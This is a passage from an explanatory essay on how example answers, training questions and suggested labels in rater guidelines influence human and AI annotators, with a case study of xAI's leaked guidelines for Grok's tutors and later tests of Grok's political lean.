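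The most substantial recent experiment, reported in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), tested how instructions affect what writers mention. Participants captioned the same 100 photographs under one of four sets of instructions. Under a basic set, 23 captions counted objects and 8 described where things were in relation to each other. Two other sets asked for both kinds of information, and the number of captions with counts rose to 38 and 43, while the number with positions rose to 17 and 21. Under each of these three sets, two or fewer captions described what happened before or after the photograph. The fourth set also asked for this, and 44 captions included it.

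Kamath and colleagues concluded that asking for one kind of information brings more of that kind and not of others. In one possible exception, statements about what was absent from a picture rose from 2 to 12 under a set of instructions that had not requested them. The generally narrow effect is evidence against assuming that an instruction about one matter will affect everything else a person writes. The experiment varied whole sets of instructions and did not isolate the examples, so it complements the student survey but does not replicate it.

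Other follow-up work has mostly built on the 2022 result without retesting it. *Blind Spots and Biases* (2024), a review of annotators' cognitive biases, cites it as a warning that instructions can prime workers. Arunkumar, Sharma and colleagues developed LINGO, a tool that helps people find and edit the features that lead to instruction bias in task instructions for language models. No larger version of the ten-student survey appears to exist.

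### What the models learned from the copies

Parmar and colleagues also asked whether the repetition harmed models. They used T5 and BART, each in a smaller ("base") and a larger version. They trained some models only on questions with the dominant pattern and others on the full training set, then tested both groups on questions with and without the pattern. The table shows how much lower average scores were on questions without the pattern, across the six benchmarks on which all four models were tested.

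| Model | Trained only on pattern questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 16% | 10% |
| T5-large | 8% | 3% |
| BART-base | 28% | 10% |
| BART-large | 22% | 10% |

The published average for T5-base is worse, 24.5%, because it includes a seventh benchmark, DROP, on which the larger model was not tested. A different model scored 75.7 on DROP's pattern questions and 31.8 on the rest. The gap disappeared after that model was trained on all the questions, so the other questions were evidently not too hard for it, and it had scored lower on them because it had not been trained on any like them.

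Parmar and colleagues reported that larger models were less sensitive to the bias. This was clearly true of T5, but the larger BART did only slightly better than the smaller one after narrow training and no better after full training. The percentages are no guide to how repetitive training data would affect a 2026 chatbot, because even the larger T5 is an older model with 770 million parameters that was trained on each benchmark separately.

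### From test questions to chatbot answers

Some people who write training data for chatbots do much the same job as the question writers. For the *Aya Dataset* (2024), an open collection in many languages, contributors followed written guidelines to write prompts and answers from scratch and edit existing ones. Instruction bias is likely in such work. If the guidelines include an example of a good answer, contributors will probably copy its opening, length and order of points, and a model trained directly on their answers can learn the same patterns without a reward model.

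Counting copied phrases can't show whether a political stance has spread too. Suppose that raters who write answers all see the gun page's good answer, which begins "Supporters of a ban point to" and then gives the opponents' reply. Many of them might use the same opening for other disputes. It puts the case for gun control first in an answer about rifles, but the case against abortion first in an answer about abortion, so any advantage of going first would favor the left on one topic and the right on the other.

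There is some evidence that the text people are shown can influence the stance of what they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant set up to argue for one side, which affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen without anyone being persuaded. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. A rater who reads one sample before starting work is under much less pressure than someone who receives suggestions with every sentence. The suggestions in the 2023 experiment also concerned the topic of the post, so the experiment offers no evidence that a sample about rifles would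 shift an answer about abortion.

The inference is weaker still for preference datasets in which raters only choose between answers that a model has written. Some of these raters may have had few examples to imitate. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) that Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers for an early dataset use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Raters who do have examples can only favour answers that resemble them, and none of the experiments with question writers measured whether people do that.

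## Experiments on how examples and suggested labels move ratings

Parmar's question writers could copy a sample's wording, but raters judge existing answers, so an example can only change their verdicts. Several experiments have measured such changes by varying the training questions, the order of the items, or machine-suggested labels. Participants judged search results, tweets and excerpts from conversations, but not a chatbot's answers, so the results apply to the gun page only by analogy.

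### Training questions with fixed answers

The oldest of these experiments varied the gold questions. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) had online workers judge whether products matched a shopper's search. The main labels were "Matching" and "Not Matching". A phone case, for instance, is related to a search for "iphone" but does not match it. Workers first had to complete 20 training questions and later met more among the real items. When they answered wrongly, the system told them the correct label and the reason. It blocked workers who made too many mistakes.

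Five groups had the same instructions and examples and judged real items, about 83% of which were "Not Matching". The groups differed in the mix of correct answers in their training questions.

| "Not Matching" among training answers | "Not Matching" items that workers labelled correctly | Share of workers' "Not Matching" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 70.4% | 90.9% |
| 23% | 71.4% | 89.5% |
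| 47% | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 80.0% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 82.8% | 91.5% |

Workers caught more of the "Not Matching" items the more often that label had been the right answer in training. Le and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, in which workers notice that one label is common and lean towards it.

The results could also mean that workers who saw few "Not Matching" answers hadn't learned when the label applies. In the group that saw the fewest, at 8%, a worker would have met only one or two such items among the first 20 questions, and may not have learned that a phone case doesn't count as a phone. If workers who saw more of these answers had merely become freer with the label, they should also have misapplied it more often. Between the group that saw the fewest and the group that saw the most, correct uses rose by 12 percentage points, while mistaken uses went from about 34% to 37%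 of the items that didn't deserve the label, with no steady trend in between. The figures for mistaken uses are rough estimates from the last two columns of the table.

The groups were also small. Of the 255 people who came to the task, 116 passed the training, which left 17 to 37 per group. Le and colleagues report no significance tests. Some workers may have remembered earlier versions of the task, in which about 80% of the items were "Matching".

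Still, the experiment shows that gold questions can shift ratings as well as catch careless raters. If "bad" is the correct rating for nearly all of a company's gold questions on politics, raters could come to expect that rating for political answers in general, even if every gold question is fair. The most accurate majority votes in the experiment (87.7%) came from the group with the most even mix of training answers, although the real items were lopsided.

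Worked examples can also improve performance on questions they don't cover. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2016), Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues gave online workers factual questions that took several web searches to answer. The workers had to find answers, not rate them, but the experiment is useful because it compared examples with other kinds of training. Of the 1,872 people who started, 748 completed at least one of the five test questions.

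| Training before the test | Correct answers | Average length of written explanation (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 492 |
| Solving two questions | 54% | 477 |
| Solving two questions, then seeing an expert's solution to each | 51% | 467 |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 625 |
| Checking two solutions by other workers | 55% | 539 |

Reading two expert solutions raised workers' accuracy by 13 percentage points on questions about other subjects. Workers who had read them also wrote explanations of their searches that were about a quarter longer, even though the instructions said the expert solutions were more thorough than necessary. In a survey afterwards, these workers rated the examples as more useful for understanding the task (4.08 out of 5) than for improving their search skills (3.25). One called them "VERY helpful in seeing how you wanted my thought process structured".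 The workers had apparently used the examples both to learn how to search and to work out what the people paying them would like.

Feedback on a worker's own mistakes had a narrower effect. People who tried a question and then saw the expert's solution became less likely to make one common error, submitting an intermediate step as the answer. But on the one test question where this error was not common, only 26% of their answers were correct, compared with 43% among people without training. Doroudi and colleagues suspect that these workers checked what they had got wrong and ignored the rest of the solution. Only about a quarter of the people who started in this group reached the test, so those who remained may have been unusual.

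Among people who checked other workers' solutions, those who had checked longer solutions tended to be more accurate later (a correlation of 0.46), but whether the solutions were right made no clear difference. This suggests that people can learn something from an example other than its verdict. For instance, a rater who fails a gold question for overlooking a closing plea may start looking for pleas and miss a false statistic.

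### What raters have just judged

The arrangement of a labelling task can change the results even when raters get no feedback. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same tutorial, with definitions and sample tweets, but the layout of the questions differed between five groups. Each group supplied three judgements per tweet.

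| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

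One layout produced a quarter more hate speech labels than another, though the tweets, definitions and examples were the same. People labelled slightly more tweets as hate speech when that question came before the one about offensive language, whether the two questions alternated or came in blocks. An earlier experiment, which Kern and colleagues summarise, found a larger difference, with 46.6% of tweets labelled as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Perhaps people who have already called a tweet offensive feel less need to call it hateful as well, though neither experiment tested that.

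Rearranging the screen can change the share of hate speech labels by almost seven percentage points. If other parts of the task changed when the guidelines were edited, a shift of similar size might therefore have nothing to do with the new text. Kern and colleagues also trained a language model on each group's labels, and the models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. The experiment can't show how much the sample tweets mattered, because every group saw them.

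The order in which annotators see items also affects their ratings. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite their own 2024 work as part of the evidence for this. In an older experiment on search results by Scholer and colleagues, people who began with documents of low relevance scored later documents higher than people who began with more relevant ones, apparently because the poor documents had lowered their standard. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this experiment in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*.

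For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people rated 1,000 Estonian texts on a scale from objective to subjective. Four months later, two of them rescored 250 of the texts, mostly ones the three had disagreed on. Their new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones (0.58 and 0.42). One of the two suspected that a run of subjective texts had made the next text seem more objective. This is one person's guess about their own judgement, but it fits the experiment on search results.

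Such contrast effects mean that an extreme bad example may make milder answers look acceptable, whereas the usual worry is that a bad example makes raters harsher on anything similar. A rater who has just read "please think of the families who have lost a child" could find an abortion answer with a gentler appeal quite restrained, and the example would then have lowered the standard it was supposed to set. The direction of the effect may depend on whether the example comes with a verdict, since Le's workers learned the correct label for the items they got wrong, while Scholer's, as far as Chen and colleagues describe the experiment, only saw documents. No experiment here compared examples with and without verdicts.

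### Labels suggested for the item itself

The largest effects come from labels that raters see next to the item they are judging. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used excerpts from recorded conversations about the pandemic and vaccination in New York. Annotators marked which of 20 themes, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism", occurred in each excerpt. Some worked alone, while others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested. Five annotators judged each excerpt, and the whole study involved 410 annotators, including those in repetitions with another model and with conversations from Boston.

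Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five people agreed with about 40% of them. This rose to 81–87% when people saw the suggestions, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. All five people agreed with 38% of the suggested themes when the interface highlighted them in advance, compared with 8% when nobody had seen them.

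The suggestions changed how common one theme appeared to be. Annotators who worked alone found four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccination decisions on data, while annotators who saw the suggestions as text found 19. This moved the theme from the rarest personal motive in the conversations to one of the most common.

People with suggestions did not seem to rush. They took longer per excerpt, though they also had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than people without suggestions. The suggestions may have helped some of them notice themes they would have missed in a list of 20. Schroeder and colleagues included no deliberately wrong suggestions, so the experiment can't separate good reminders from undue influence.

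A worked example in the guidelines is a weaker cue than a suggested label, because the rater saw it earlier and it concerned a different answer. Beck and colleagues tested something closer to that situation. They had 2,784 participants each look at ten tables from company reports and judge whether an emissions figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. Everyone then judged the same seven figures, and the two groups did equally well, so early experience of a good or bad assistant had no lasting effect.

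This result doesn't show that earlier items never matter. Participants received no feedback on the first three figures, so those who overlooked the errors had no reason to become suspicious. The task also had objectively correct answers, yet success still depended heavily on how well participants understood the rules. They caught 82% of the planted misprints but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the definitions. There was no group without suggestions, so the low figure may reflect the difficulty of the rules as much as trust in the AI, but "preachy" is much harder to apply than a definition of carbon emissions.

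These experiments suggest that a label on the item being rated can influence the rating very strongly, and that labels on other items have a smaller and less predictable effect. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ so much. A sample verdict in the guidelines also has the employer's authority behind it, which the AI's suggestions in these two experiments did not.

### Three ways to get the same ratings

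Suppose a rater studies the gun page and then marks down an abortion answer because it quotes statistics for only one side. Without the gun page, the rater would have passed the answer. At least three processes could explain the lower rating.

One mechanism is anchoring, in which a value or label seen beforehand pulls a later judgement towards it. A rater who has just seen the word "bad" next to a passage of one-sided statistics thinks of the same verdict more easily. The earlier label doesn't have to be informative. In the best-known demonstration, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, a number from a wheel of fortune affected people's estimates of an unrelated quantity.

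Another possibility is that the example taught the rater what the vague word "preachy" means. The best evidence that a word's definition can change how people rate comes from Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*. They asked 354 people in the United States to rate news articles for four types of bias on a six-point scale. For each type, a participant received one of three definitions from the research literature, in a short or a long version. "Linguistic bias", for example, could mean slanted word choice, grammar that hides who did something, or demeaning labels for people.

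Average ratings for linguistic bias were 3.77, 3.40 and 2.97 under these three definitions. The ratings depended on which idea the definition described, and adding explanation and examples of the same idea made little difference. Participants found all the definitions about equally clear, so confusion did not cause the differences. For three of the four types of bias, including political bias, definitions affected the ratings of articles with middling scores more than those of clear-cut ones. Many answers on contested questions would probably fall in that middle range.

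However, the definitions of political bias had the smallest effect, moving average ratings by at most 0.19 points. People who shared a definition also agreed with each other far more about political bias than about the other types. Participants seem to have had a fairly settled idea of political bias before they read any definition. If raters have an equally settled idea of what "balanced" means, a single example will not easily change it. Wessel and colleagues' definitions did not take sides, though, and they described bias in news articles, where readers have had much more practice spotting it than in chatbot answers.

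The last possibility is compliance. The rater may think the abortion answer is fine and not at all preachy, but mark it down because they suspect the company wants that. Le and colleagues noted a crude form of this, in which a worker who believes that 80% of the correct answers are the same chooses that answer every time and gets paid. Some workers told Doroudi and colleagues that examples revealed what the requesters wanted, which suggests a more conscientious form of compliance. In the emissions experiment, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect on their work, but the bonus was small and rewarded the correct figure rather than agreement with an employer's opinion.

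The hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues can't show whether its detailed guidelines led raters to set aside their own views or taught them what "hateful" covers, because either would have raised agreement.

Two changes to an experiment could separate the explanations. In one version, raters would watch a coin toss decide whether the sample answer gets the verdict "good" or "bad". That verdict would give them no information about what a word means or what the employer wants, so any influence it had would be anchoring. In another version, the company would write the verdict as usual, but raters would later judge similar answers anonymously, with guaranteed pay and a request for their own opinion. Raters who had only been complying would then return to their earlier standard.

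| Explanation | Verdict decided by a coin toss | Anonymous ratings, own opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Effect remains | Effect remains, at least for a while |
| Learning what a word means | Effect disappears | Effect remains |
| Compliance | Effect disappears | Effect disappears |

Real raters would probably show a mixture, and the size of each drop would indicate how much each process contributed. The processes would be hard to separate in a rater who learns that this company uses "preachy" for one-sided statistics, applies the word that way at work, and uses it differently at home. That rater has learned a meaning, but the anonymous ratings would look like compliance.

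The reward model receives the same data in every case, but the person writing the guidelines needs to know why raters responded as they did. A clearer statement of the ground would help if the word was unclear. But if raters are guessing what the company wants politically, a written explanation may achieve little as long as the gold questions and suspensions contradict it.

### The missing study on political examples

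No published experiment appears to have varied one political example in rater guidelines and measured how raters then judged answers on other topics. This is the main gap in the evidence on worked examples. For instance, nobody appears to have measured whether including an example of a bad answer about rifles changes ratings of answers about abortion, in which direction, or by how much.

The closest experiment is by Wessel and colleagues, who randomly assigned the instructions, used real political material and measured the effect on hundreds of articles. But they gave the competing definitions equal numbers of examples, and they deliberately left out edge cases and negative examples because these could change how people interpreted a definition. The bad answer on the gun page is a negative example, and the question here is whether it changes interpretation in that way. They also did not test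 whether a definition of one type of bias affected ratings of another, which they leave to future work.

Each of the other experiments lacks a political subject, a change in the examples, or a test on other items. Doroudi and colleagues found an effect on new questions, but those questions had correct answers, and a better search method works for any of them. There may be no comparable skill that carries over from rating items about guns to rating items about abortion.

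The existing results are therefore compatible with an example influencing ratings of a wide range of other items, influencing only a narrow range, or pushing ratings in the opposite direction (a contrast effect). For now, any figure for how far a political example's influence spreads is an assumption.

### AI graders

Language models now do some of the rating, with the instructions in their prompt, and they appear to be more sensitive to those instructions than people are. Wessel and colleagues gave the same articles and definitions to four models. Changing the definition of political bias moved the average ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by up to 0.40 points and those of the older GPT-4o by up to 0.76, compared with 0.19 for people. The models were more sensitive than people for every type of bias, except that a small Llama model gave almost every article the lowest score for gender bias under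 all the definitions. The models' stated confidence barely varied, so a company could not use it to spot ratings that depended on the wording. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general notion of bias to the task, whereas models follow the given text more literally. If so, a worked example that clearly states the reason for its rating might govern a model's ratings more strictly than a person's. It is less clear how a model would apply an example that gives only the rating.

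Labels and neighbouring items can also affect AI graders. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older type of program. They hid the source labels, showed them correctly, swapped them, or replaced them with official-looking but uninformative badges. Swapped labels and badges affected the models' rankings and the reasons they gave, although the summaries were the same. The effect was much weaker when a model had to take notes with quotations from the source and then score the summaries using only those notes. The badges resemble the coin toss, but they looked credible, so a model may have treated them as real information. In the 2024 experiments by Chen and colleagues, older models mostly scored documents lower after a series of highly relevant ones, as people do, but the larger Llama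 2 model did the reverse in the longest batches. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) explores whether giving the model a personality reduces this effect. None of these studies put a political example in the prompt and tested its effect on other topics, although that would be cheaper with models than with people, because researchers can give the same model the same answers with and without the gun page.

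## xAI's border-crisis example

The gun page is invented, but a leaked document contains real examples of the same kind. In February 2025, Business Insider described the guidelines that Elon Musk's company xAI gave to the people who rate and rewrite answers for its chatbot, Grok. xAI calls them "AI tutors" and required new tutors to read the document. It listed ten principles, including "be unbiased", and labeled good sample answers "a shining example of what Grok should be" and bad ones "a violation of our principles".

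Some of the instructions were more openly political than the principles. Snoswell writes in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that tutors had to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, they also had to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. The Pratt Perspective's *Grok AI*, a secondhand summary, adds that the document listed racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism as "social phobias", topics Grok should avoid unless a user raised them.

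### Three grounds for one verdict

One sample prompt asked what the US government was doing about the border crisis. xAI marked the answer as a violation and added a written analysis, which is more than the one-word reason on the gun page. But raters can learn from an analysis what is wrong with one answer and still not know how far it applies to others.

A simplified version, with invented wording, makes the problem easier to see. Someone asks the question in 2024. The chatbot replies that the Biden administration has sent more agents to the border, restricted asylum claims and worked with Mexico to stop migrants further south. The verdict is "violation", and the analysis objects that the answer repeats the government's account and leaves out complaints that it has lost control of the border. A tutor could take any of these grounds from it:

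- Critics: an answer about any government's actions must include its critics.
- Enforcement: an answer on immigration must say that enforcement is too weak.
- Biden: an answer must not excuse the Biden administration, the government then in office.

The sample answer is bad under all of them, so a tutor can't use it to work out which is right. They lead to different verdicts on other answers. Suppose the chatbot gives three answers that don't mention any criticism. When asked what Texas is doing about abortion, it lists the state's near-total ban, the penalties for doctors and the money for pregnancy centres. When asked in 2024 what the US government is doing about gun violence, it describes the 2022 law that tightened background checks for buyers under 21. When asked the border question again in February 2025, after Donald Trump has taken office, it reports that the government has declared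 an emergency, sent troops and cancelled asylum appointments.

| New answer | Critics | Enforcement | Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas abortion law | Violation | Not covered | Not covered |
| Federal gun law, 2024 | Violation | Not covered | Violation |
| Border, February 2025 | Violation | Violation | Not covered |

The critics ground applies to both parties. It would make Grok mention supporters of abortion rights in the Texas answer, gun owners' groups in the gun answer and refugee advocates in the 2025 border answer. The enforcement ground changes only answers on immigration, always in the same political direction. The Biden ground has the widest partisan effect because it covers everything one administration did, but it stops affecting answers about current events once that administration leaves office.

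The bottom row of the table is less certain than it looks. Read literally, the 2025 answer fails on the enforcement ground because it doesn't call enforcement too weak. A tutor might find it absurd to expect that of an answer about a crackdown, conclude that xAI really wanted answers to favour strict enforcement, and pass the answer. Another tutor might read the Biden ground as a rule against excusing whoever is in office, and fail the same answer for being too kind to Trump. The right rating for the same prompt may have changed with the president, and two careful tutors could disagree about whether it did.

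The procedure for any worked example is to list the reasons that would each produce the verdict, then look for prompts on which those reasons lead to different verdicts. Here three ratings are enough, because each reason gives a different set of verdicts. A company could have its tutors rate the three answers to find out which reason they had inferred, or it could choose the reason itself and state it in the document.

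The rest of a document can also support one ground over another, much as lawyers study a court's reasoning to find the basis for its decision. "Be unbiased" supports the critics ground. The instruction to look for "woke ideology" supports the other two, because it shows tutors that the company expects bias from the left. The analysis may also contain a clue. If the fault was omitting criticism in general, a complete analysis of the invented answer would also have noted the absence of refugee advocates who thought the asylum limits were cruel. An analysis that notes only the absence of people who wanted a tougher border gives tutors a reason to infer a narrower and more partisan ground. Even the phrase "border crisis" could influence tutors, who may take it as xAI's preferred description.

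### The word "however"

Another sample prompt in xAI's document asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people. xAI faulted the answer for using the word "however" and wanted "a hard yes" instead.

In everyday English, racism means prejudice or hostility based on race, and by that definition the answer is plainly yes. Some scholars and activists reserve the word for prejudice backed by social power, which would mostly rule out white Americans as its victims. A chatbot could answer yes and add that some people use the word differently. Depending on its wording, that caveat might give the user useful information or retract the answer.

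The example seems to conflict with the principle "be unbiased" if that means leaving disputes to the user. Snoswell quotes the document as also warning that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and a hard yes confirms one side's view of a dispute about race. But Snoswell reports that tutors also had to avoid answers that claim both sides have merit when they do not. If the correct answer is simply yes, adding "however" creates a false balance and the hard yes is unbiased.

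The two instructions are compatible if tutors can tell which questions have one correct answer. The document's principles don't seem to settle that, and the example settles it for only one question. This may be the example's most important effect, because a tutor who learns that xAI thinks this question has one correct answer may treat others the same way. Those are likely to be questions on which the tutor or the company already feels certain.

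A tutor could again draw different rules from the example: that yes-or-no questions need a yes or a no (directness), that an answer should not water down a true statement (accuracy), or that Grok should reject progressive ideas about race (politics). If a user asks whether it is possible to be racist against Black people and the chatbot replies, "Yes. However, many complaints are exaggerated," the answer breaks the directness and accuracy rules but not the political one. If the user asks whether abortion is murder and the chatbot describes both positions, the answer complies with the accuracy rule because the dispute is about values. But it breaks the directness rule, under which the tutor would have to decide whether the answer should be yes or no.

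Musk's later statements suggest which ground he would favour. In March 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) described a post in which Musk praised Grok as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked if America is on stolen land. Grok had answered "No". But in Musk's screenshots, ChatGPT's short answer was "yes" and Claude also ended on "yes". Only Gemini, which called the matter complex, had really avoided the question. Grok differed from ChatGPT and Claude in which answer it gave, so a tutor who had seen the post would have good reason to doubt that directness was all the company wanted. The post came a year after Business Insider's report, though, and Musk may not have written or even read the document.

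xAI has also given Grok an instruction that points the other way. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the system prompt for Grok 4, which is the text that a deployed chatbot receives before each conversation. When a subjective political question demands a certain format or a partisan response, Grok may ignore the demand and give a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Under that instruction, Grok could refuse to answer the stolen-land question in one word.

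By contrast, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) counts qualifications such as "however" and "although" in a model's favor. Researchers gave six models pairs of requests from opposing political sides, and an AI grader checked the answers for such qualifications, among other things. Grok 4 acknowledged opposing views in 34% of its answers, about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (35%) and less often than Claude Opus 4.1 (46%). If the racism example had taught tutors to penalize "however" everywhere, and their ratings had dominated the training, Grok's figure would probably be lower. The example may have affected only a narrow range of answers, or later training may have overridden it.

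### A correction or a new slant

Defenders of the document can argue that chatbots already leaned left and that xAI was correcting that lean. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers on contentious topics. Andrew Hall of Stanford, one of the study's researchers, wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025.

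If raters share the slant, the rule "be unbiased" may not correct it, because slanted answers will look balanced to them. Specific examples could help more. Similarly, detailed guidelines worked better than a short definition in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. xAI also explained its verdicts, so a tutor who disagreed at least knew what the company objected to.

The difficulty with this defence is that an example favouring the right may improve a chatbot that leans left, but it will keep pushing the chatbot to the right after the lean has disappeared unless someone measures the result and removes the example. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) also reports that most people in the study preferred neutral answers, even to answers that matched their own party's views. That supports the critics' position more than it supports a hard yes,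 except on questions where one side is simply wrong.

One xAI worker told Business Insider that "we're training the MAGA version of ChatGPT", a remark that Lee quotes in *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be Non-Woke or Truthful, Not Both*. The remark is evidence of how one worker understood the project, but it doesn't prove what xAI intended. A tutor who believes the goal is a chatbot for Trump's supporters will tend to read the border example as a political instruction, even if its author only wanted Grok to mention critics.

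Lee, a Bloomberg columnist, argues that xAI was trading truth for ideology. Snoswell, who researches AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, says that every company builds its values into its chatbot and that Musk's are unusually easy to see, but criticizes xAI for claiming objectivity while programming in a viewpoint. The document fits that description reasonably well. Its principles could belong to any company, but its examples and lists of things to look for lean in one political direction. However, the public learned about the tutors' guidelines only through a leak, so the openness that Snoswell credits to Musk did not extend to them.

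### Grok's answers in 2025 and 2026

If the document pushed Grok to the right, tests of its political answers might show it. Researchers and journalists have run many such tests, and the results depend heavily on the version of Grok and the kind of question.

The New York Times compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions under system prompts xAI used at different times in 2025. By July 11, the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, according to The Decoder's summary, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt and named the left under a July prompt. The reporters recreated the older versions by changing only the prompt, so tutors' ratings can't explain the shift. A business version of Grok that didn't use these prompts gave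 more neutral answers, similar to ChatGPT's and Gemini's.

Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination under the July prompts. xAI's racism example is about discrimination, so this is evidence against the example having changed Grok's answers on the whole topic, but it is weak evidence because Grok might have leaned further left without the example.

The Brookings Institution's *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Grok was the only mainstream chatbot to have moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass, a 62-question quiz, but that the Pew Research Center's shorter quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". The researchers thought the most likely cause of the shift was fine-tuning, the stage at which ratings are used. Their main example was an answer that Musk promised to fix "in the morning", which had changed by the next day. A change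 that fast could easily have come from the system prompt, which the Times had shown could have such an effect.

Anthropic's test rated Grok 4 as 96% even-handed, level with the best of its rivals, but the test was run with xAI's system prompt switched on. xAI reported a less flattering result in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The company asked Grok pairs of questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and an AI judge scored the difference in tone from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias). The average was 0.36, though the score doesn't measure which side Grok favoured. xAI added that its system prompt sharply reduced political bias.

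In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six models about 30 political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then recorded which side's arguments each answer contained. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* lists the results.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
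| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite counts Grok among the most balanced models, which is true of its answers taken together, but 73% of them gave only one side, compared with 43% of Claude's. A preference for firm answers could produce this pattern, with Grok choosing the left on some questions and the right on others. But ChatGPT, which was not trained on xAI's document, was one-sided even more often. The 30-word limit also left little room to present a second side.

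Grok's answer on trans rights gave only the right-leaning side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that this matches Musk's public position and suggests that someone intervened on that topic. A worked example that affected answers on only one topic could produce this result, but so could a sentence in a system prompt or training data chosen for the purpose.

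In October 2026 the research studio Convovo told models to name one candidate in nearly 500 US races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. When the researchers turned off web search for a sample of 30 races, Grok made no choice in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. Its preference for Republicans therefore seems to have come mostly from what it searched for and found. Tutors may have influenced how Grok searches, but the border example is unlikely to have taught it to consult Turning Point Action's website.

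Other tests from 2026 also found a lean to the right. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of the other three favoured the left. Two larger studies have compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes. One of them, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), used four AI models to judge 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral, and it particularly favoured politicians on the economic right.

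Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, found a more complicated pattern in the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's version read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans but only about half of Democrats. It moved the most conservative politicians further right and the most liberal ones further left. A simple push to the right would have moved both groups the same way. Encyclopedia articles also differ greatly from the chat answers in xAI's document, so these studies are weak evidence of what effect the document's examples had.

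### Why the tests can't isolate the document

These tests all measured the finished product, and none compared Grok with a version trained without the document, so they can't show where Grok would have stood otherwise. If Grok tested as left-leaning, the document may have had no effect, or it may have moved Grok halfway to the centre from further left. A right-leaning result could have many causes other than the document.

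System prompts are the best documented of these. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and that the chatbot soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes two earlier changes, in February and May, that xAI blamed on employees acting without approval. The February change was an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. It came to light in the same month as the tutors' document, so comparing Grok before and after that month would mix their effects.

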